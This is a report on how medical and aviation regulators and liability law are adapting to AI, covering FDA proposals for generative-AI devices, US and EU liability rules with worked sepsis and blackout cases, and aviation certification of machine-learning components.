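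The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers get clearance, says the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function from the company UpDoc in December 2025. The department and Innolitics may be using different definitions. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational system wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the language model apparently does not make the treatment decisions.

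The paper would rate a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low risk. Telling a patient how to adjust an insulin dose would be high risk, even if the software only gave information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

Its central idea is to assess *competence*, as medicine does with doctors. Examiners test a sample of a trainee's knowledge and skills rather than every case the trainee might meet, and colleagues then supervise the trainee's work. For a device, assessment would begin with benchmarking, a large set of tests that don't involve patients. These would check, among other things, whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended role, calculates doses correctly and performs equally well for different groups of patients. They would also check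 its calibration, and false confidence would count as a safety failure.

The developer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. testing on records of past patients
2. a silent run
3. conversations with actors playing patients
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a study that follows patients forward in time, in some cases a randomised trial

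Riskier devices would need more rigorous tests, and many would not need a trial. The developer would have to test the finished product, because the same language model can behave differently with other instructions and safeguards.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam works for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions about heart disease can usually also recognise when a patient is confused or has misread a label. A language model may have one ability without the other. It may also have seen the exam questions in training, which the paper acknowledges is a problem for public benchmarks. A fault in a widely used model can also affect many more patients than one doctor's blind spot, because it can be present in every hospital that uses the model at once.

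The paper also suggests measuring a device against either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. If the panel's standard is 95 percent correct and the median clinician scores 80 percent, a device that scores 85 percent meets only the median-clinician standard. That lower standard might be reasonable where patients would otherwise have no doctor, but patients whose own doctor is better than the median could be worse off.

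The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants developers to test a device on each task it is meant to perform and state where it is unreliable. It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default, while the FDA is concerned that patients often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for tests that device makers already perform. Her more basic criticism is that the FDA's paper does not explain how developers should specify what a generative device must do, although the pass marks have to come from that specification.

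### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release measures one version of a model on one set of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy's clients would also spend less before they had any sales. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

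The trade works only if monitoring finds problems quickly. One option in the paper is for clinicians to review a sample of real outputs. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous reassurance in 1 of every 1,000. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month will take five months on average to find the first dangerous one, and by then there will have been about 250. They could find problems sooner by concentrating on conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the checking. Those systems could read every conversation, but they might miss the same dangers the chatbot misses.

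Hospitals told the FDA that monitoring should be the manufacturer's job and that many hospitals lack the resources for it, according to MedTech Dive. But manufacturers may not fully control their products, because many devices will run on a language model from another company, which could update it without warning. The paper raises the question of how manufacturers should detect such changes. It suggests that model developers voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, but acknowledges that they have little incentive to do so.

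The FDA is already trying a version of the trade on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real use without the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. By early November the FDA had announced no decision, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Congress may act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would define which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology. The bill would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until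 1 December.

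## Who is responsible and who pays when an AI-assisted decision causes harm

The FDA can order a manufacturer to recall a device, but it does not compensate people injured by the device. To get compensation, they have to sue or settle with a doctor, a hospital or a developer. *Liability*, a legal duty to compensate, is separate from moral responsibility. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if nobody there behaved badly, while a utility whose carelessness caused a blackout can owe nothing.

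### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A conventional program follows rules that its programmer wrote, so its maker is responsible for faults and its operator for misuse. A learning system derives its rules from data, and some systems keep changing after they are sold, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what the system will do. Since the machine cannot bear blame either, Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some harms.

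Critics such as the philosopher Deborah Johnson reply that any gap in responsibility results from human choices about how to build and use the technology. A hospital cannot predict which patients a sepsis model will miss, but it can learn from a silent run that the model misses four in ten. Someone then decides whether to install it, where to set the threshold and how many nurses will answer the alerts. Hospitals cannot foresee every mistake a junior doctor will make either, but they are to blame if they leave junior doctors unsupervised.

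The reply leaves two problems. First, some harm will occur even when the developer, the hospital and the clinician have all taken reasonable care. Nobody is to blame for such harm, but the law can still decide who pays for it, as it can with a drug's rare side effects. Second, several parties may each have contributed a little, as the developer, the utility and the operator did in the chlorine example.

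### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. By absorbing the blame, that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. She was partly responsible, because she had some control and failed to use it. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a system that seldom fails,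 and only she faced criminal charges.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign blame when an AI cannot bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault in cases involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a harmful weight-loss plan. About a third put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, they shifted some of its share to the victim or the person using the AI. None of the cases involved a hospital or a power grid, so the study cannot show how much blame would shift to a clinician.

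Many doctors expect to be blamed when an AI-assisted decision causes harm. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports the concerns of ten physicians. One said of a prescribing decision that "it's still 100% on me". Another did not know how to document decisions about an AI recommendation, because the record could matter in court. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

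In medical imaging, the practitioner who receives the AI's advice remains responsible for the patient's safety. According to the National Academies report, this is unusual, because in many other safety-critical fields the maker must show before deployment that the system is safe without relying on human intervention.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. The main dispute is usually over the breach, which means giving care below the *standard of care*. Courts traditionally based this standard on what other doctors customarily do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the United States and Germany towards asking what a competent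 doctor would do in the circumstances.

The shift matters because using AI is not yet customary. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. Outside medicine, US courts have long been willing to find a common practice careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio. Many tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost.

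The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned the comparison into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Htin argues that the formula breaks down for a clinician who cannot check the AI's output at any reasonable cost, and who is therefore not negligent for failing to check it. But the hospital and the developer had precautions of their own available, so the formula can still be applied to them.

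Patients who sue the developer usually do so under product liability law, claiming that the product had a faulty design, departed from its design, or came with inadequate warnings. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the *learned intermediary rule*, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what they need to know. A developer that tells doctors about its model's weaknesses may therefore have a defence even if the patient never heard of them. The rule makes less sense for a chatbot that patients use without a doctor.

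The device's route to market can determine whether a patient can sue the developer. A federal statute bars states from adding to the FDA's requirements for a device, and a successful lawsuit can count as an added requirement, so the statute can block the claim. This is called *pre-emption*. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that pre-emption blocks most claims about devices with premarket approval, because the FDA has reviewed their safety in detail. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims about a device with 510(k) clearance, which involves a less detailed review. Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so their developers usually lack this protection, as do developers of software that is exempt from FDA review.

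When several parties are at fault, state rules determine who pays. Suppose a jury awards a family $1 million and puts 20 percent of the fault on the doctor, 50 percent on the hospital and 30 percent on a developer that has since gone bankrupt. Under *proportionate liability*, each pays only its own share, and the family receives $700,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the full $1 million from the hospital. A few states still apply *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who is even 1 percent at fault receives nothing. Victims in those states could lose all their compensation if blame shifts from an AI to them, as it sometimes did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

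### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Liability is *strict*, meaning that the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

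The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an earlier product under the new rules. So hospitals will have tools under both sets of rules for years.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists a product's ability to keep learning among the factors that courts must now consider. The defect test is hard to apply to a tool known to make errors. A sepsis model that its developer advertises as catching 60 percent of cases has not obviously malfunctioned when it misses one. A claimant would have a better case if the model caught only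 30 percent, or if the manual did not say that each hospital needs its own threshold.

Manufacturers could previously argue that a defect arose only after the product left their hands. Legal 500 explains that they lose this defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within their control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) states that a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as they can supply updates. A developer that could have corrected a model's drift but did not may therefore be liable for the consequences.

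Two further rules address the problem that the developer holds most of the evidence. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, adds that the court can require it in an understandable form and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees it. Courts must also presume a defect in some situations, including those below, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

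- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

The second of these presumptions will gain force slowly for AI because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, although the rules for medical devices already apply.

The Directive sets two conditions for another presumption. The AI system must be too complex for the claimant to explain how it caused the harm, and the claimant must show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's description omits the second condition.

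EU countries have to write the Directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day. Matheson reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft. The countries with drafts have also interpreted the Directive differently in places, although it is meant to leave them little room to depart from it.

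The Directive covers claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A patient who thinks a hospital used a sound product carelessly must bring a fault-based claim under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier through disclosure duties and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Patients therefore get the most help with evidence in claims against the developer, while the help available for a hospital's mistake depends on the country.

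A hospital, or anyone else, that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now*. The Directive also covers organisations that develop a product for their own use. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software should also count as a product. Its final report is due in late 2027.

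### Blackouts and nuclear accidents

Electricity customers have much weaker claims than patients. In the United States, terms of service approved by state regulators often exempt a utility from paying for outages caused by ordinary negligence, so customers must show gross negligence, roughly a reckless disregard of an obvious danger. After New York's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain met that standard against Con Edison. But the state's highest court rejected the claim of a tenant who fell on a dark staircase, because the landlord was the utility's customer for that part of the building. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits.

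Liability rules vary across Europe. Germany limits compensation for property damage to €5,000 per customer when a network operator was only ordinarily negligent. Its Federal Court of Justice has also treated electricity at too high a voltage as a defective product, which made the network operator strictly liable for ruined household appliances. This argument is harder to make after a blackout, because the operator supplied no electricity that could be defective.

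Supporters of these limits argue that one mistake can affect millions of customers, who would all pay for unlimited liability through their bills. But the limits also leave people who suffer an outage to bear most of the loss, and give the utility less financial reason to prevent outages.

Under the main international conventions on nuclear liability, only the operator of a plant is liable for nuclear damage, and it is liable regardless of fault. Lawyers call this *channelling*. A farmer whose land is contaminated does not have to find out whether a valve, a contractor or a control program failed. The operator must hold insurance or equivalent funds, and it can recover what it pays from a supplier only in narrow cases, such as when their contract provides for it.

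The result is similar in the United States, where other companies can be legally liable but compensation comes from the same pool of money. Each plant's owner buys private insurance, and if that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm an accident could do. After Fukushima, compensation far exceeded the insurance, and the Japanese state had to lend the plant's owner the money.

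Channelling liability to the operator saves victims from a dispute between defendants. It also protects suppliers, including one whose faulty part caused the accident, unless their contract with the operator makes them pay. This protection matters less for a nuclear operator, whose engineers can inspect what it buys, than for a small hospital using a model it cannot inspect.

### A missed case of sepsis

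Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis model and copies its alert threshold, 37, from a larger hospital. It doesn't follow the manual's instruction to test the threshold locally. At 2 a.m. a patient scores 22, so the model raises no alert. A doctor sees her soon afterwards and notes a fever and a fast pulse, but is reassured by the lack of an alert and moves on to another patient. She receives antibiotics at 8 a.m. and dies two days later.

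| Claim against | What her family must show | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have acted on the fever and pulse | Patient's chart, record of what the doctor saw on screen, expert opinion | Hospital, except the expert opinion |
| Hospital | It should have tested the threshold | Log of settings, local test results, minutes of the committee that approved the model | Hospital |
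| Developer | The model or its warnings were defective | Results and complaints from other hospitals, development tests, manual | Developer, except the manual |

The claim against the hospital looks strong under Hand's formula. Suppose a local test would have cost $100,000 and shown that a threshold of 14 catches 60 percent of cases, while 37 catches only 30 percent. With 300 sepsis patients a year, the copied setting misses 90 patients whom the lower one would have caught. Assume that each miss delays treatment by six hours, that 15 percent of these patients would have died anyway, and that each hour's delay raises mortality by 4 percent, the figure that Dutta and colleagues cite. Mortality then rises to

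15% × 1.04⁶ ≈ 19%

which is between three and four extra deaths a year. At $1 million per death, the expected loss is about $3.6 million, so the test would have been worthwhile even if the extra alerts cost another $500,000 in staff time.

But the family must also prove that the delay caused this death, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. Of the roughly 17 deaths among the 90 patients, between three and four are due to the delay. On these figures, the chance that hers was one of them is

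(19% − 15%) / 19% ≈ 21%

which is well short of 50 percent. The delay would have to last about 18 hours before it doubled the risk of death. The hospital's decision therefore kills several patients a year, yet no family can win on the statistics alone. They would need evidence about the individual, such as blood results showing that her organs began to fail only after 5 a.m. Some US states also compensate for a *lost chance* of survival, in proportion to the chance. German law shifts the burden of proof on causation to the defendant if the medical error was gross.

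In the United States, the developer's best defence is that it instructed the hospital, in the manual, to do the test. Pre-emption probably ends the claim if the model has premarket approval, but the claim can continue if the model has 510(k) clearance or is exempt from review. The family can obtain internal documents after suing, though many states keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors confidential.

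In the EU, the family could ask a court to order the developer to disclose its test results, if the product was new enough for the Directive to apply. If the results showed that the model performed much worse than advertised, the family would have good evidence of a defect. If the model performed as stated and the only mistake was the threshold, the family's claim would be against the hospital, and the Directive would help only if the hospital counted as a manufacturer.

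### A wrong switching order

In the second case, a tool recommends that a grid operator open a switch to relieve a heavily loaded line. A neighbouring line is out of service for repair, but the grid company's data still list it as available. The tool's overload check therefore passes, and the operator accepts the advice. The remaining line overloads and disconnects, and 40,000 customers lose power for five hours. A woman whose home ventilator has a two-hour battery suffers brain damage. Food spoils in freezers, and a factory loses a day's production.

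In the United States, the woman would probably have to show that the grid company was grossly negligent. A single wrong entry is unlikely to be enough, but a year of ignored complaints about the same data feed might be. The proof would be in the company's own error reports, control-room recordings, and logs of what the tool recommended and what the operator saw, all of which the company holds. Without a regulator's investigation, she may not even learn that an AI tool was involved.

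The developer does not have the utility's protection, but it can argue that its software calculated correctly from false data. The woman would then have to show that a safe design would have checked the list of lines against live measurements. An engineer would need the developer's design documents and the tool's input data to give an opinion on that. The factory has a weaker claim, because US courts generally reject product liability claims for lost profits alone.

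Under the EU's new Directive, the woman and the households with spoiled food could sue the developer without proving fault and could ask for disclosure. The factory could not, because only natural persons can claim and damage to property used exclusively for work is not covered. If the grid company had built the tool for its own use, the woman could bring the same claim against it as the manufacturer. If nuclear-style channelling applied to grids, she would have to prove only that the blackout injured her.

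### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave participants a scenario in which a doctor treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added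 Germans, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

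The doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every group. That doctor had also given an unusual dose, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose is the fairest way to isolate the AI's effect. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.2 points for either dose in the 2020 sample, but by only 0.4 in the 2023 US sample. The two studies recruited people through different companies and excluded many who failed comprehension or attention checks, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made almost no difference when the dose was unusual.

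Radiologists seem more likely to be blamed for an error when they disagreed with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. That fell to 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong, a third sided with the patient.

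Error rates matter in court because jurors otherwise hear only about the alert that turned out to be right. At Michigan, 87 percent of version 2's sepsis alerts were false alarms, counting each patient once. That rate doesn't excuse dismissing an alert without looking, but it helps explain how a doctor could honestly mistake a real alert for a false one.

Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. In a later experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent found against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading first also counters automation bias, so radiologists have both a legal and a safety reason to do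 it.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists also have a legal incentive not to disagree with the AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them in court. This can lead to unnecessary scans and follow-up for healthy people. A hospital that wants its staff to catch the AI's errors would be asking them to take a legal risk each time they override it.

All of these studies used short written cases. Participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. In the chemotherapy studies, the researchers told participants, or let them assume, that the treatment had caused the harm. The results are better evidence of what shifts opinions than of how often doctors would lose real trials.

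### Who could have prevented the harm

Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Each of the main groups in the 2026 debate favours a rule that puts more of the burden on someone else.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for a flaw in the training data or an update that changes a model's answers, since a hospital may be unable to see either. But the argument is unconvincing for the sepsis threshold, because the developer did not know how common sepsis was on those wards, while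 the hospital had the records and instructions to use them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, wants the FDA to make clinician oversight central to its regulation of these devices. This could reduce harm when clinicians can check the output, such as a marked area on a scan. When they lack the time or independent evidence to do so, it would create a moral crumple zone. Cockburn (2026), writing for the trade association techUK in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, shares Htin's objection to rules that only require a person to be present.

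In court, developers can also dispute that their software caused the injury, as the companies behind the TruDi navigation system have done. A court can settle that question only with detailed logs, and the developer decides what the product records. Htin would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained injury unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would encourage developers to keep good records, but a developer could follow such a standard and still sell a model that misses most cases.

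Htin prefers this approach to strict liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation and be poorly suited to software that changes. The EU's Directive partly addresses his objection about changing software by making manufacturers liable for updates within their control. His objection about innovation is stronger for small developers, who may be unable to insure against rare but very large claims.

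Insurers could put pressure on all three parties. If a local test lowers a hospital's premium by more than the test costs, the hospital has a reason to do it before anyone is hurt. Some insurers are moving towards excluding the risk instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Insurers can reasonably argue that they cannot price a risk without claims data, and that one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once. But a small developer without cover may be unable to pay a large claim, and under proportionate liability the patient would then bear the developer's share of the loss.

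One alternative would borrow part of the nuclear liability rules. The patient would claim from the hospital, which would carry insurance and could recover the money from the developer if the AI model was at fault. The patient would no longer have to work out who held which log. The hospital would have a strong reason to test thresholds, give staff enough time and demand good records from its suppliers. This would be fair only if the hospital's contracts gave it access to the developer's evidence and a right to be repaid. A small hospital buying from a dominant supplier may be unable to negotiate either.

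## How aviation certifies systems, and how it is adapting to machine learning

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show a regulator evidence that each system is safe enough, whereas a hospital that buys a sepsis model may never see the developer's test results. The aviation regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Their process works well for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line, but poorly for machine learning.

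### One function, from hazard to code

In many airliners, computers read the pilot's controls and move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that point the nose up or down. There is no mechanical link between the controls and the elevators.

Certification of this function starts with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways the function could fail and judge the worst credible effect of each. Losing all control of the elevators could destroy the aircraft, so they class that failure as catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and the *development assurance level*, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system.

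| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |

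The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them:

(1/10,000,000) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, so the aircraft needs several elevator computers. Suppose it has three, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers then have to look for a shared cause, such as the failure of a common power supply, that could disable all three.

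DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, prescribes a development process and does not measure a failure rate. The target of less than one failure in a billion hours, often mistakenly applied to level A software, belongs to the system safety assessment, where engineers apply it to hardware. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that the software guidelines avoid failure probabilities on purpose. Unlike a part that wears out, a programming error gives the same wrong result in every aircraft whenever the same conditions occur, and no practical amount of testing could show that such conditions arise less than once in a billion hours.

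The assurance level determines how hard the developer must look for mistakes. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At levels A to C, many of the objectives concern tracing between requirements, code and tests. Suppose the aircraft must prevent its pilots from overloading the tail at high speed. The software team turns this into a requirement to limit the elevator's movement above 300 knots, then into detailed requirements for one routine, then into code. Each line of code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement must have tests. If a line serves no requirement, the team must justify it or remove it.

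The team also measures how much of the code its tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code limits the elevator when "speed is above 300 knots and the flaps are up", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

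### Why learned models break the chain

Pai's example of a learned function is an alert that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign. A conventional program counts the detections in 12 images and raises the alert if there are enough.

The network learns how to recognise the sign through training, not from written instructions. Training sets its numerical weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. Measuring test coverage becomes meaningless because, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image could achieve 100 percent coverage. The network's output can also change subtly when developers convert it from the powerful computers used for training to limited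 aircraft hardware.

Learned models also upset the division between numbers for hardware and process for software. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are as systematic as a programmer's. But no one can list them all in advance, and chance determines which images it meets. Pai therefore defines its probability of failure as

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

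If the network misses signs partly covered by snow, it will fail more often in Oslo than in Madrid, even with identical software. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets as well as assurance levels for learned components, but existing guidance does not explain how to turn a target for the aircraft into one for the network.

Pai's method works backwards from the hazard. The crew are supposed to watch for signs themselves, so losing the alert counts as a minor failure, with a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The engineers divide this limit among the possible causes and account for two signs per flight, which gives the learned component a limit of 2 in 10,000.

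Suppose the program needs at least 6 detections in 12 images, and misses are independent. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, the alert fails for about 1 sign in 20,000, well within the limit. If the network misses the sign in 20 percent of images, the alert fails for about 1 sign in 250, which is far too often.

But the misses are unlikely to be independent. Pai's example assumes the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the system needs to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Snow that hides the sign in one image will hide it in all 12. If that happens with 1 sign in 1,000, the alert will fail five times as often as the limit allows, however good the network is on clear days.

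Mathematical proof can replace some testing. According to Christensen and colleagues, a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computing time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also tested safety nets, which pair a network with a table of corrections. These restore a form of tracing, because the network learned to reproduce an advice table, and each entry in that table acts as a requirement. The same approach can't be used for recognizing road signs, because nobody can write a table that covers every possible view of a sign.

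### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this gap. Its draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft leaves the hazard assessment and the software and hardware standards unchanged and adds a stage between them. Developers treat the model and its data processing as one unit with its own requirements. They collect and check the data, train the model, and verify it against those requirements. They then write the aircraft software under DO-178C and confirm that the model still performs as it did after training. *Learning assurance* is the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

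The August 2025 version of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Developers must train them offline and not let them change in use. The standard also excludes systems above level C, so under it a learned model could warn pilots about signs but could not control the elevators. Christensen and colleagues cite work that made learned models compatible with conventional methods up to level C, including a model that classifies runway signs, but they consider standard testing insufficient above that level.

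The draft also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, which the committee is handling separately. Human factors are central to the sign alert, because its minor rating depends on pilots continuing to look for signs after they get used to the alert.

The committee had not published the standard by late October 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A second version is meant to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

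### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA (2026) groups AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. The sign reader could belong to any of several levels, depending on what the aircraft does with its output.

| Level | Relationship with people | Example with the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions | Counts signs for a later maintenance survey |
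| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | Warns the pilots |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Brakes, but the pilots can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | Stops an aircraft with nobody on board |

EASA considers the severity of a failure as well as the system's level, because a Level 1 tool could give advice that leads to a crash and a Level 3 tool could control something trivial. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B.

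EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal sets general requirements, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other parts of aviation. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance and not law. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August.

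The table compares the provisions of the two documents. Most of the first column comes from EASA's statements to a trade magazine, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Much of the second column is less certain because it comes from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the paper's opening chapters.

| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed third issue |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Traceable, checked for quality and representative of the operating domain, with independent sets for training and testing | Similar evidence, extended to training scenarios and stores of knowledge |
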